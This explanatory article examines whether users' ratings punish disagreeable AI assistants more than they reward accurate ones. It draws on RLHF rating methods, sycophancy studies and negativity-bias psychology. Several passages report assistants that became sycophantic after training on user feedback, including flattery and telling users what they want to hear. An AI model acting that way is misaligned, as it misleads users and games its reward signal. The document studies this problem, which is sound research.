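# Why users punish disagreeable assistants more than they reward honest ones

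## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect people's ratings of the replies and use them to compare and train models. Many researchers suspect that people mark an assistant down for being rude, critical or contrary more than they mark it up for being right. If so, training on ratings would steer assistants away from accurate but unwelcome remarks. The evidence is mixed, and it is harder to weigh because people mean different things by the claim.

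Suppose a user asks an assistant about a plan to sell weekly boxes of bread by subscription. Each box costs $14 to bake and deliver and sells for $12. The user expects to make a profit with enough subscribers, but each new subscriber adds $2 a week to the loss. The assistant could say bluntly that the plan cannot work and that the arithmetic is careless. It could say tactfully that the demand looks real but the price is below cost, and suggest charging $16. It could say that new ventures depend on many factors. Or it could call the plan inspired and wish the user luck.

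Most people would guess that the blunt reply gets the lowest rating. The reason for the low rating would be harder to identify, because the blunt reply does several things at once.

The blunt reply disagrees with the user. Disagreement here means saying that a user's claim or judgment is wrong or doubtful, in whatever tone, so the tactful reply disagrees just as much. The blunt reply also contains criticism, which is a negative judgment of the user's own work, conduct or character. Disagreement and criticism often occur together, but an assistant that corrects the date of a battle is only disagreeing, and one that shares a user's low opinion of their own essay is only criticising. Rudeness is a disrespectful manner, whatever the content. It would have been rude for the assistant to add that a child could have spotted the mistake, or to sneer at a sound plan. Coldness is a lack of warmth without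 disrespect, as when an assistant gives its verdict with no encouragement or sign of interest.

Refusal differs from disagreement because the assistant does not do what the user asked. It could warmly decline to write a forecast that hid the loss from investors without saying whether the plan was sound. Refusals still lower ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model at Meta to predict which replies would earn a "Love" reaction. They noticed that it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom react well to them. A data set with many refusals could therefore seem to show users punishing honesty when the assistant had not contradicted them.

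### From a rating to a training signal

Developers collect ratings in a few formats, and each loses some information. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes versions with five-step or eight-step scales, on which the rater can also mark how much better the winner is. Early work with the eight-step scale kept only which response won, as have other projects since. A rater who loathed a blunt reply then counts the same as one who found it slightly worse, so strength of feeling affects the training data only through the number of people who share it. Both responses may also be wrong, so winning a comparison doesn't show that a response is correct.

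Raters can also score a single response, typically from one to five. On the same textbook's example scale, the top score is for a response that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". Because one score covers both truth and manner, a middling score may go to a reply that is true but curt or to one that is pleasant but half right.

Thumbs and emoji reactions come from ordinary users who volunteer them, and few do. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a Love reaction. The team labelled messages with a heart 1 and all others 0, so contented and furious users who clicked nothing produced the same label. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a useful clarifying question, but gave one later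 to the final answer. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and pleasantries are most common. A model trained on those clicks came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions and to flatter users more.

To train an assistant on any of this, developers usually build a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict how well a response will be liked. They need one because people could not rate every response produced during training. In preference-based training, the assistant writes responses, the reward model (or sometimes a rater) scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely, by an amount that depends on the training method. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they were and used the resulting preference model as their main reward. They used their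 models of thumbs-up clicks and continued chatting only to help select training examples, because they judged those models too easy for an assistant to exploit.

Developers normally train a production assistant on several such signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response among the things the company considers, and explains that their relative weights shape the resulting model. In April 2025 the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra signal in an update of GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal. A bias in user ratings can therefore have a large or small effect on a model, depending on what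 else the developers reward.

It also matters who does the rating. A paid annotator comparing two verdicts on a stranger's plan for a bread business has no pride at stake, but the plan's owner does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. The worry is that this person will reward agreement. Findings about annotators may therefore not apply to users, or vice versa.

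### What researchers call sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or the circumstances do not warrant it. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, and showed that researchers apply the word to behaviours that have little in common. They sort these behaviours by whether the assistant defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or by implication.

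All of these can occur in the bread case. An assistant that confirms that growth will bring a profit openly defers to a false position. One that calls the plan inspired flatters the person. The vague reply is an implicit case because it leaves the user's error uncorrected. Research has concentrated on the first kind. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with open agreement with a checkable mistake, 12 with open praise of the user's abilities or work, and one with implicit deference to them.

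In the survey, 94.3% of experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they agreed much less on what it is. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), giving unwarranted praise an average of 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21. Their ratings matched poorly, and the reliability of a single expert's judgment was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. This disagreement affects which models are judged sycophantic. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice, ranked it as the least. About three quarters of the experts also believed that users prefer sycophantic responses, but that is professional opinion, and the question here is whether measurements of users support it.

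Users, too, see flattery as more than one thing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) asked 877 people in three samples to read conversations and rate the chatbot. Their ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. Excitement went with favourable views of the chatbot, obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, and uncritical agreement with a mixture. An experimenter who combines all three in one "flattering" assistant may wrongly conclude that flattery has no effect on users' opinions, because the good and bad impressions cancel out.

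### Three versions of the claim

The *weighting claim* is that disagreeableness affects a rating more than accuracy does. "Disagreeableness" is used loosely here for disagreement, criticism, rudeness or coldness, depending on which a study varies. Because the claim compares two qualities of a reply, an experiment to test it has to vary tone and correctness separately, in the same task and for the same kind of rater.

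The *neutral-point claim* concerns only how agreeable the assistant is. According to this claim, users rate a disagreeable response further below a neutral one than they rate a flattering response above it. This is a special case of what psychologists call negativity bias, the tendency of a negative item to affect judgment more than an equally strong positive one.

The *reporting claim* holds that annoyed users report more often than satisfied ones. It could be true even if every user judged fairly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 100 are annoyed. If one in a hundred satisfied users clicks thumbs-up and one in ten annoyed users clicks thumbs-down, the log will contain nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. A developer who read that log as a poll would conclude that most users were unhappy. To test the reporting claim, researchers have to find out what the silent users thought, for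 instance by surveying a random sample of them.

Another invented example shows how the weighting and neutral-point claims differ. Raters give a neutral response 4.0 out of 5, a flattering one 4.1 and a disagreeable one 3.2 when all three contain the same mistake. Correcting the mistake adds 0.2, whatever the tone. The honest but disagreeable response therefore scores 3.4, which is 0.6 below the mistaken neutral response and 0.7 below the mistaken flattering one. Accuracy makes up only a quarter of the 0.8 points lost by being disagreeable rather than neutral.

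Both claims hold in this example. Disagreeableness lowers the score by 0.8, while accuracy raises it by 0.2 and flattery by 0.1. But either claim can be true without the other. If flattery scored 4.8, gains and losses around the neutral response would be equal, so the neutral-point claim would fail while the weighting claim still held. If flattery stayed at 4.1 but accuracy raised the score by 0.9, only the neutral-point claim would hold.

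The claim omits that a neutral and accurate reply scores 4.2, higher than mistaken flattery. Training on such ratings would push an assistant to drop its disagreeable manner but not the truth, provided it could tell the truth without being disagreeable. The tactful reply in the bread case may do that. Tact would recover most of the missing 0.8 if users object to the tone, but no wording would recover all of it if they object to hearing that the plan loses money.

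### Why a neutral arm is needed

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that compare a flattering assistant with a critical one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the best known. Both studied what the paper calls social sycophancy, which is affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. In one, 804 people read a reply to an invented personal conflict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Half of the assistants affirmed the user's actions and half did not. In both experiments, participants rated the affirming assistant's responses about 9% higher in quality.

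That is good evidence that people prefer affirmation to its absence. It cannot show whether the 9% is a reward for affirmation, a penalty for withholding it, or some of each. The invented ratings from above make the problem plain once a second case stands beside them:

| Invented case | Disagreeable | Neutral | Flattering | Loss below neutral | Gain above neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mainly punish | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
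| Raters mainly reward | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The neutral-point claim is true only in the first case. In a study without the neutral column, the gap would be 0.9 in both cases, and adding participants would not help to tell them apart.

To measure the effects of affirmation and challenge separately, a study needs a neutral arm, in which the assistant does neither. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one because affirming and challenging may each have their own effects. Its neutral assistant stayed impartial and offered several perspectives. Two of its five studies added a challenging assistant that questioned the user's views, and gave all three assistants identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The identical instructions matter as much as the neutral arm, because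 they keep the challenging assistant from also being ruder. The studies that compared only the sycophantic and neutral assistants, such as one of 391 people seeking advice, could measure the benefit of affirmation but not the penalty for a challenge.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gives a small example of how a third arm can change the interpretation of a result. Participants' average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Compared with the balanced chatbot, opposition lowered trust and reinforcement apparently added none. Without the balanced chatbot, the other two scores would suggest that agreement wins trust. However, a chatbot that lays out both sides is doing something useful, so some of its score may reflect that usefulness, which would make the neutral point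 too high. The vague reply to the bread plan has the opposite problem. It takes no side but is also unhelpful, so using it as the neutral arm would set the neutral point too low.

The assistant as shipped is often a bad substitute for a neutral point. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a default assistant with three versions of the same model instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one of its two experiments, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four. Participants rated the objective version well below the default on respect, satisfaction and trust, and neither sycophantic version significantly above it. At first sight, this large loss with no significant gain confirms the neutral-point claim.

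The default version was not neutral, however. On a benchmark with two possible answers to each question, where an even-handed assistant would agree with the user's stated view 50% of the time, the default agreed 71.7% of the time, the strongly sycophantic version 89.5% and the objective version 54.8%. On this measure, the objective version was the closest of the four to neutral, and none agreed less than half the time. The ratings could therefore mean that people reward agreement only up to a point, rather than that they punish disagreement. But users may still have been punishing disagreement, because the researchers had told the objective version to point out flaws in users' reasoning, and it may well have seemed critical in live conversation.

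Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the same experiment cannot settle the weighting claim either. Their instructions changed agreement and conversational tone together, and they measured accuracy on benchmark questions, not in the conversations that participants rated.

### Ceilings and missing units

Even with a proper neutral arm, a rating scale can create an artificial asymmetry. Participants in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions gave the default assistant an average satisfaction of 4.41 out of 5 and the objective version 3.76, a drop of 0.65. Only 0.59 of the scale remained above the default, so even if every participant who talked to the strongly sycophantic version had given it full marks, the gain would have been smaller than the drop. The closer the neutral rating is to the top of the scale, the more any data set will look like punishment without reward. The ceiling also shrinks the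 apparent credit for accuracy, since the rating of an already well-liked reply has little room to rise when the reply is right. Near the bottom of the scale the distortion reverses, because a user who gives one star to mild disagreement cannot rate an insult any lower.

Researchers can check whether the ceiling of a rating scale has hidden an effect. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people see distant policy risks, many participants who chose 5 may have held a stronger view than the scale allowed. The study refitted its results with a Tobit model, which treats answers at either end of the scale as "at least this much" or "at most this much", and found no sign that the ceiling had hidden an effect. When assistants' average ratings are above 4, few claims about those ratings should be accepted without a similar check.

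A less visible difficulty is that the steps on a rating scale need not be equal. Suppose raters give a critical reply 3, a neutral one 4 and a flattering one 5. If their actual liking for the three were 10, 20 and 22 on a finer scale that nobody can see, criticism would lower liking by ten units and flattery would raise it by two. If it were 10, 12 and 22, criticism would lower it by two and flattery would raise it by ten. The order of the replies is the same in both cases, but the neutral-point claim is only about which of the two distances is larger, and that differs between them.

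Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, warn that treating the steps between ratings as equal can produce false effects, conceal real ones and even reverse the order of group averages. In a sample of 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, they counted 71 analyses of variance and 84 t-tests on such data. Both methods treat the steps as equal. They recommend models that treat the ratings as ordered categories. These models estimate distances on an underlying scale, but require an assumption about its shape.

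Even if all of that is in order, the critical reply may have been more critical than the flattering one was flattering. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* raises this objection against the whole psychological literature on negativity bias. It quotes Peeters and Czapinski, who wrote that when a negative stimulus has more impact only because it was more intense, the result is "simply a trivial intensity effect". Unless researchers fix in advance what makes a good thing and a bad thing equally strong, the article argues, any difference in impact can be explained away as a difference in intensity, and nobody can confirm or refute the hypothesis. The objection is serious for studies of assistants, but researchers may be able to meet it. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants rate how much their assistant had validated and challenged them. With such ratings, an experimenter could choose a flattering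 and a challenging assistant that are similarly far from the neutral one, then ask how much people like them.

The problem is worse for the weighting claim, because tone and accuracy have no common unit. An experimenter can make accuracy seem to matter more by comparing a slightly cool tone with a ruinous financial error, or make tone seem to matter more by comparing an insult with a misspelt name. It would be more informative to measure how many additional errors raters will accept to avoid a given rebuke. The result would hold only for that rebuke and that kind of error, so the weighting claim needs testing across a range of both.

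## Why bad behaviour outweighs good when people judge people

Suspicions about how users rate assistants draw heavily on older research into how people judge each other. In a typical experiment, participants learn a few good and bad things about a stranger, then say how much they like the stranger or what they expect the stranger to do next. The bad things usually affect their answers more. Psychologists have found this many times, but the result depends on which quality people are judging and on whether they learn the good and bad things together.

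Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, trace one explanation to the psychologists Kanouse and Hanson (1972). Good experiences are more common than bad ones, so people come to expect them, and a bad experience is further from what they expected. If strangers' treatment of someone averages +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, a kindness worth +2 is one step better than usual, while an insult worth −2 is three steps worse. Kanouse and Hanson also thought that bad qualities get extra weight only when they are in the same object as good ones and can't be separated from them, as when a rancid taste ruins a bowl of soup however good the other ingredients are.

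Rozin and Royzman divided negativity bias into four elements. One of them, *negative potency*, means that a bad event affects people more than a good event of the same objective size. In American presidential elections, for example, the president's party loses votes because of a short-term economic downturn but gains almost none from an upturn. Potency is hard to demonstrate without a common measure such as money, and even with money, Rozin and Royzman could not reliably find it in their unpublished data on plain gains and losses.

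*Steeper negative gradients* means that as an event comes closer, a bad one gets worse faster than a good one gets better. In 1948 the psychologist Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food at the end of an alley and away from an electric shock there. As the rats got closer to the end, the pull away from the shock rose more steeply than the pull towards the food. *Negative differentiation* means that people draw more distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Rozin and Royzman counted 31 words for kinds of pain and 14 for kinds of pleasure.

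They considered *negativity dominance* the most robust of the four. It means people judge a mixture of good and bad more harshly than the sum of their judgments of the parts would predict. Suppose losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. Someone who does both should feel neutral. If that person feels worse, potency cannot be the reason, because the larger win already compensates for it.

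The neutral-point claim, that a disagreeable reply loses more than a flattering one gains, is about potency, whereas dominance matters when a single reply is both accurate and rude. In the invented ratings used earlier, simple addition put a correct but disagreeable reply 0.6 below a mistaken neutral one. Dominance would put it lower still, because rudeness would also reduce the credit for being right, while a polite reply would keep that credit in full.

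### How much more the bad counts

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) collected evidence from fields as different as trauma, friendship, learning and smell. They concluded that bad events generally have larger or longer-lasting effects than good ones, with hardly any exceptions. They asked members of a psychologists' mailing list for help, used the roughly 100 responses as a starting point, and then looked for studies that compared good with bad, especially ones with a neutral control group. They aimed for breadth, so the review is good evidence that the pattern is widespread, but it can't be used to estimate how much stronger bad is on average. The search was also not systematic, and respondents may have recalled striking effects more readily than studies that found nothing.

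The experiments on impressions are the most relevant part of the review. In 1965 Anderson gave participants lists of traits that supposedly described a person, using good and bad traits that earlier ratings had put equally far from neutral. He wanted to show that people average what they know about someone, but the bad traits had more effect than averaging would predict. Participants also rated people with only bad traits further from the middle of the scale than people with only good ones. Hodges later tested pairs of traits and found that the average predicted the impression only when both traits were good.

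Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis disputed part of this in 2000. They pointed out that almost all the evidence came from judgements of people with both good and bad traits, and they found no negativity bias when they compared wholly good people with wholly bad ones. Rozin and Royzman took this as a sign that the bias in impressions reflects dominance rather than potency, although Anderson's result points the other way. The disagreement matters for research on assistants because, if Lupfer and his colleagues are right, an experiment that gives one group a consistently flattering assistant and another a consistently critical one might find equal gains and losses, even though a single snide remark in an otherwise friendly conversation could still do disproportionate harm.

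Fiske (1980), in *Attention and weight in person perception*, measured attention as well as judgment. Across a preliminary study and a main one, 126 undergraduates rated the likability of 16 people shown in photographic slides. In the main study, they saw two photographs of each person's behaviour, relating to sociability and civic activism. Participants changed the slides themselves, so Fiske could record how long they looked at each. She had established in advance how good or bad each behaviour seemed, and could work out from the ratings how much weight participants gave each photograph.

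A simplified example shows how the weights are calculated. Suppose one behaviour is worth +2 on its own and another −2. If participants weight them equally, a person who does both should score 0. If the person scores −1 instead, the bad behaviour had three quarters of the weight, since ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −1. Fiske found that participants gave extra weight to bad behaviour and to extreme behaviour, and looked longer at both. She varied the two qualities separately, so bad behaviour did not get extra weight simply because it was more extreme. This partly answers the objection that studies of negativity bias compare strong bad things with weak good ones. Her result also suggests that an assistant's mild curtness should matter much less than an insult.

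In some settings the imbalance is large. Baumeister and colleagues cite a 1961 study of job interviews by Bolster and Springbett, in which it took 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to change the minds of interviewers who initially favoured a candidate, and 8.8 favourable pieces to change the minds of those initially against. But hiring a bad employee may do more harm than turning away a good one, so some of the difference may be ordinary caution, which someone rating a chatbot's reply has less reason to exercise.

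Manner can also affect judgments of ability. Berry and colleagues filmed people talking about themselves and showed the recordings to strangers. The more negative emotion words the speakers used, the less likable and competent the strangers thought they were. Positive emotion words had no significant effect on either judgment. The researchers suggested that people expect positive talk at a first meeting and so learn little from it.

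### What a single act reveals

The best-known explanation of negativity bias in impressions is based on diagnosticity, which is how well a behaviour separates one kind of person from another. In 1979, Reeder and Brewer argued that people expect some kinds of character to limit behaviour more than others. For example, people expect an honest person not to steal, but accept that a thief may pay for most things. Skowronski and Carlston developed the idea in studies from 1987 onwards and in a 1989 review.

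Their argument has four steps. People use what they see to sort others into categories such as honest and dishonest. Some behaviours help more than others with this sorting; stealing, for example, reveals more about honesty than running does. People give these more helpful behaviours more weight. Bad behaviours usually help more than good ones, because people expect consistently good behaviour before they call someone good but need only a few bad acts to call someone bad.

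Suppose considerate people are rude on 5% of occasions and inconsiderate people on 40%. A rude act is then eight times as likely from an inconsiderate person as from a considerate one. A polite act is only about 1.6 times as likely from a considerate person, because considerate people are polite on 95% of occasions and inconsiderate people on 60%. These likelihood ratios measure the strength of the evidence, so one rude act is stronger evidence of inconsiderateness than one polite act is of considerateness.

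An observer updates their opinion by multiplying the odds by these factors. Suppose they believe that 90% of people are considerate, or odds of 9 to 1. After one rude act from a stranger, the odds fall to 9 to 8, so the chance that the stranger is considerate drops from 90% to 53%. One polite act would have raised it only to 93%. If the observer starts at even odds, it takes five polite acts to outweigh one rude one. Anyone who reasoned correctly from these figures would reach the same conclusions, so a heavy penalty for rudeness need not be a mistake or an emotional reaction.

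Riskey and Birnbaum concluded in 1974 that once someone has done evil, even an unlimited number of good deeds may not restore a favourable impression. Diagnosticity can explain this if wicked people do ordinary good deeds almost as often as decent people do. Each good deed then multiplies the odds that the person is decent by a factor close to 1, so even many good deeds may barely change the impression.

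Rozin and Royzman asked a few hundred psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time at the risk of the murderer's own life, to be forgiven for one killing. The median answer was 25. They argue that heroic rescues are surely as rare and as revealing as murders, so diagnosticity alone cannot explain why one rescue does not balance one murder. However, the question was about forgiveness, so the students might have thought the rescuer brave and good and still believed that saving others did not make amends to the victim.

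### Why ability works the other way

When people judge ability, good performance can be more diagnostic than bad. Skilled people often fail at hard problems, but unskilled people rarely solve them. If skilled people succeed 40% of the time and unskilled people 5%, the figures for rudeness apply with good and bad swapped.

| Invented case | Considerate or skilled people | Inconsiderate or unskilled people | What one instance suggests |
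|---|---|---|---|
| Rude act | 5% | 40% | Inconsiderate, by a factor of 8 |
| Polite act | 95% | 60% | Considerate, by a factor of 1.6 |
| Success at a hard problem | 40% | 5% | Skilled, by a factor of 8 |
| Failure at a hard problem | 60% | 95% | Unskilled, by a factor of 1.6 |

Skowronski and Carlston found this reversal in their experiments. Dishonest acts affected participants' judgments more than honest ones, but intelligent acts affected them more than stupid ones. Someone who behaved very intelligently once and stupidly three times still struck participants as intelligent. This matches the table, where one success and three failures leave the odds at about 2 to 1 in favour of skill.

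Negativity bias is a reason to expect users to penalise rudeness heavily, but not to expect them to leave accuracy unrewarded. If users recognise a correct answer to a hard question and treat it as a sign of ability, they should give the assistant a lot of credit. But suppose a competent assistant gets 1% of easy questions wrong and an incompetent one gets 20% wrong. The incompetent assistant is then 20 times as likely to get an easy question wrong, while the competent one is only about 1.2 times as likely to get it right. An error is therefore much stronger evidence about competence than a correct answer, so an assistant that mostly answers easy questions would gain little credit for being right and lose a lot for being wrong.

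The reversal for ability may help accurate assistants less in their ratings than in users' beliefs about them, because a star rating or a thumbs-up is closer to an overall impression than to a prediction. In the 1987 experiments, Skowronski and Carlston asked participants to predict what someone would do next, not to say how much they liked that person. In 1992, Martijn and colleagues asked for overall impressions of people who were honest or corrupt and also clever or stupid. Participants rated every combination except honest and clever worse than an average of the two traits would predict. Stupidity therefore lowered the overall impression disproportionately, even though observers learn more about someone's ability from cleverness than from stupidity.

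### Rarity, similarity and other explanations

Bad things might have more effect because they are bad, or because they stand out. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) calls these valence-driven and distinctiveness-driven explanations, and describes the question as still contested. Valence-driven explanations often appeal to evolution: an animal that overlooks a meal goes hungry for a while, but one that overlooks a predator may die. If the distinctiveness-driven explanation is right, a good thing that stood out equally would have just as much effect.

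Bad things may stand out because they are less alike. In *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, Koch, Alves and colleagues (2016) discuss the density hypothesis, which holds that good things resemble each other more than bad things do. In *Why good is more alike than bad*, Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017) offer it as an alternative to explanations based on feelings and motives. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Koch works, gives the example of visits to the dentist. Most are uneventful and much the same, so people don't dwell on them, but bad visits can be bad in different ways. Polite replies from an assistant are also much alike, while a rude one may be sneering, impatient or patronising.

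Bad things may also carry more weight because they are rarer. In *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, Sperlich and Unkelbach reanalysed pooled data from experiments in which people come to like or dislike a neutral image because it appears alongside a pleasant or unpleasant one. They found no negativity bias, and suggested this was because such experiments usually show equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant images, whereas unpleasant things are rare in everyday life.

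Studies with 785 participants varied the proportions of pleasant and unpleasant images, as Sperlich and Zorn (2026) describe in *Negativity Bias*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind. One group saw four shapes with pleasant images and one with an unpleasant image, and the other group saw the opposite. In both groups the rare image had the stronger effect. Rarity thus produced a bias in either direction, although the experiments did not rule out that badness itself also has an effect.

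Other evidence suggests that such an effect exists. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* cites several findings that hold when researchers control for diagnosticity or salience. *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain* reports larger electrical brain responses to negative pictures than to positive ones, even though the two were equally frequent, extreme and arousing. This result is hard to explain by rarity alone, although participants had still seen unpleasant things less often over their lives. A stronger brain response also does not necessarily mean a lower rating.

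Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, showed that bad impressions can outlast good ones even when people don't give bad experiences extra weight. People tend to avoid those they dislike, so they seldom learn that a bad first impression was wrong. A mistaken good impression leads to more meetings, which correct it. Denrell adds that bad impressions are more likely to change when people meet often whether or not they like each other. Similarly, a user who abandons an assistant after one rude reply would never see the polite ones that might have followed, but someone whose employer requires them to keep using it would see them.

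Negativity bias has a counterpart, the *positivity offset*, which is a tendency to treat nearly neutral things as mildly good. Cacioppo and his collaborators combined the two by proposing that liking starts slightly above zero, and that bad things lower it faster than good things raise it. A simple version might be liking = 1 + good − 2 × bad. Something with 0.5 units each of good and bad would score +0.5, while something with 3 units of each would score −2. This model fits evidence, cited by Rozin and Royzman, that the bad outweighs the good only when both are strong.

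The same formula shows why an experimenter should not use the middle of a scale as the neutral point. A reply with nothing good or bad in it scores 1. A mildly critical reply, with 0.25 of bad, scores 0.5, so users still like it and the criticism looks harmless. But it scores 0.5 less than the neutral reply, while equally mild flattery would score only 0.25 more.

The 2001 reviews also disagree about memory. Baumeister and colleagues found limited evidence that people remember bad things better, and thought other influences were stronger. Rozin and Royzman concluded that people generally remember good things better, especially after a long delay. Walker and colleagues followed people's memories for up to four and a half years and found that feelings about bad events faded faster than feelings about good ones. Someone who clicks thumbs-down right after a rude reply may therefore record a stronger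 reaction than they would report in a survey months later.

### A curt reply from a polite assistant

Assistants are almost always polite, much more so than people, so a curt reply is much stronger evidence about an assistant's manners than a polite one. Suppose well-mannered assistants are curt in one reply out of 200 and ill-mannered ones in one out of 20. A curt reply then raises the odds that an assistant is ill-mannered by a factor of 10, while a polite reply raises the odds that it is well-mannered by a factor of only 1.05. A user who started with no opinion would need to see 50 polite replies to outweigh one curt one.

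Rarity also leads to this prediction. A curt reply stands out among polite ones, so it should attract attention and have more effect than it would among other curt replies. Kanouse and Hanson's explanation supports the same prediction, since constant politeness raises users' expectations. But a brilliant reply from a usually mediocre assistant is also rare, so it should attract attention and have more effect too.

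The explanations differ more about users who know the assistant well. On the same figures, a new user with no prior opinion would put the chance that the assistant is well-mannered at only 9% after one curt reply. A user who had already received 100 polite replies would still put it at about 91%. Experience with the assistant should therefore protect its reputation, but might not protect the rating of the curt reply, which would be just as unusual and perhaps more surprising. A developer who collects a rating for each reply could record a much lower rating from someone whose opinion of the assistant had hardly changed.

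Sperlich and Unkelbach also have evidence that people can judge a whole group differently from a single item. In a second set of studies, with 1,200 participants, they paired either one or four members of a group with pleasant or unpleasant images. Pairing one member affected ratings of the whole group as much as pairing four, but the rare unpleasant pairing had no more effect than the rare pleasant one. If users judge an assistant's replies as they judge members of a group, one curt reply could affect their overall opinion as much as several would, and so could one unusually kind reply.

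Researchers could test whether rarity drives the penalty by showing two groups the same curt reply. It would be the only curt reply in twenty for the first group, while half of the second group's replies would be curt. The first group should rate the reply much lower than the second if rarity matters, but the ratings should be similar if curtness is simply unpleasant.

Diagnosticity makes less clear predictions about polite disagreement. When a user asks an assistant to check a proof and it finds a subtle mistake, the user may see the correction as success at a difficult task. Diagnosticity would then predict that the user will give the assistant a lot of credit. But a user who takes the correction as a slight would treat it as bad behaviour, however polite the wording.

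## Why honest critics are disliked although honesty is prized

People prize honesty in friends, partners and colleagues, yet they often dislike the person who tells them that their essay is dull or that they have lost a bet. One reason is that they may see an unwelcome truth as coldness or spite rather than honesty, and they think false praise is honest if they believe it. Whether people resent a critic or feel grateful depends largely on whether the criticism is about them, what motive they see behind it, whether they can use it, and how much time has passed.

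### Character, warmth and competence

Many psychologists think people judge each other mainly on warmth, meaning their intentions towards others, and competence, meaning their ability to carry those intentions out. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) called these "the two universal dimensions of human social cognition", and argued that people judge warmth first and give it more weight. If so, a critic who seems cold will find it hard to compensate by being clever. The order matters less when users rate assistants, since they can read a whole reply first, but the extra weight on warmth would matter a great deal.

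Goodwin (2015), in *Moral Character in Person Perception*, objects that this notion of warmth mixes friendliness with morality. Some earlier researchers counted trustworthiness as a warm trait, although people can be trustworthy without showing affection. Goodwin's example is the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was highly principled but notoriously severe with his students.

*Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation* (Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin, 2014) separates character from warmth. Participants rated how useful each of 170 traits would be for judging a person's character, warmth and abilities. On a nine-point scale, a group of eight traits that included honesty, fairness and loyalty averaged 7.64 for character but only 5.50 for warmth.

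Participants then rated people they knew, or American presidents. After adjusting for the overlap between moral and warm traits, the researchers found that purely moral traits such as honesty explained almost eight times as much of the variation in overall impressions as purely warm traits such as sociability. In two further experiments, participants read lists of traits describing people in 12 roles, from surgeon to shop cashier. Moral traits had more influence than warm ones in nine roles and about the same influence in the other three. The difference was smaller when participants read 235 obituaries from the *New York Times*. Information about character explained just over two and a half times as much of the variation in those impressions as information about warmth, though warmth still had an independent effect.

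In the experiments, the researchers told participants about a person's traits, and participants who rated acquaintances had known them for some time. Someone who has just received a harsh verdict has to work out whether it came from honesty or from something less admirable, so honest critics may not be favoured as much as these results seem to suggest.

A person could value honesty more than anything else and still dislike an honest critic, because they may not give the critic credit for being honest. Suppose, as an invented example, that character makes up half of an overall impression, and warmth and competence a quarter each. A blunt, accurate critic loses two points for warmth and gains one for competence, so the overall impression falls by 0.25. If the recipient also adds a point to character for honesty, the impression rises by 0.25 instead. If the recipient suspects spite and takes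 a point off for character, it falls by 0.75.

Goodwin and his colleagues found that the advantage of moral traits over warm ones grew with the importance of a person's role. So users who see an assistant as they would a shop cashier may give honesty less weight relative to friendliness than they would in a close friend.

### Harsh reviewers

Criticism can make someone seem more competent but less warm. The psychologist Teresa Amabile demonstrated this in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983). In one experiment, according to the blog The Dish (2014), she edited two book reviews by the same *New York Times* reviewer into a positive and a negative version each, then showed excerpts to 55 students without naming the reviewer. The students thought the author of the negative versions was more intelligent and competent but also, in Amabile's words, "less warm and more cruel, not as nice".

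Negative reviewers seemed more expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful, according to Amabile's abstract, which the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reproduces. The students apparently took negativity itself as a sign of intelligence.

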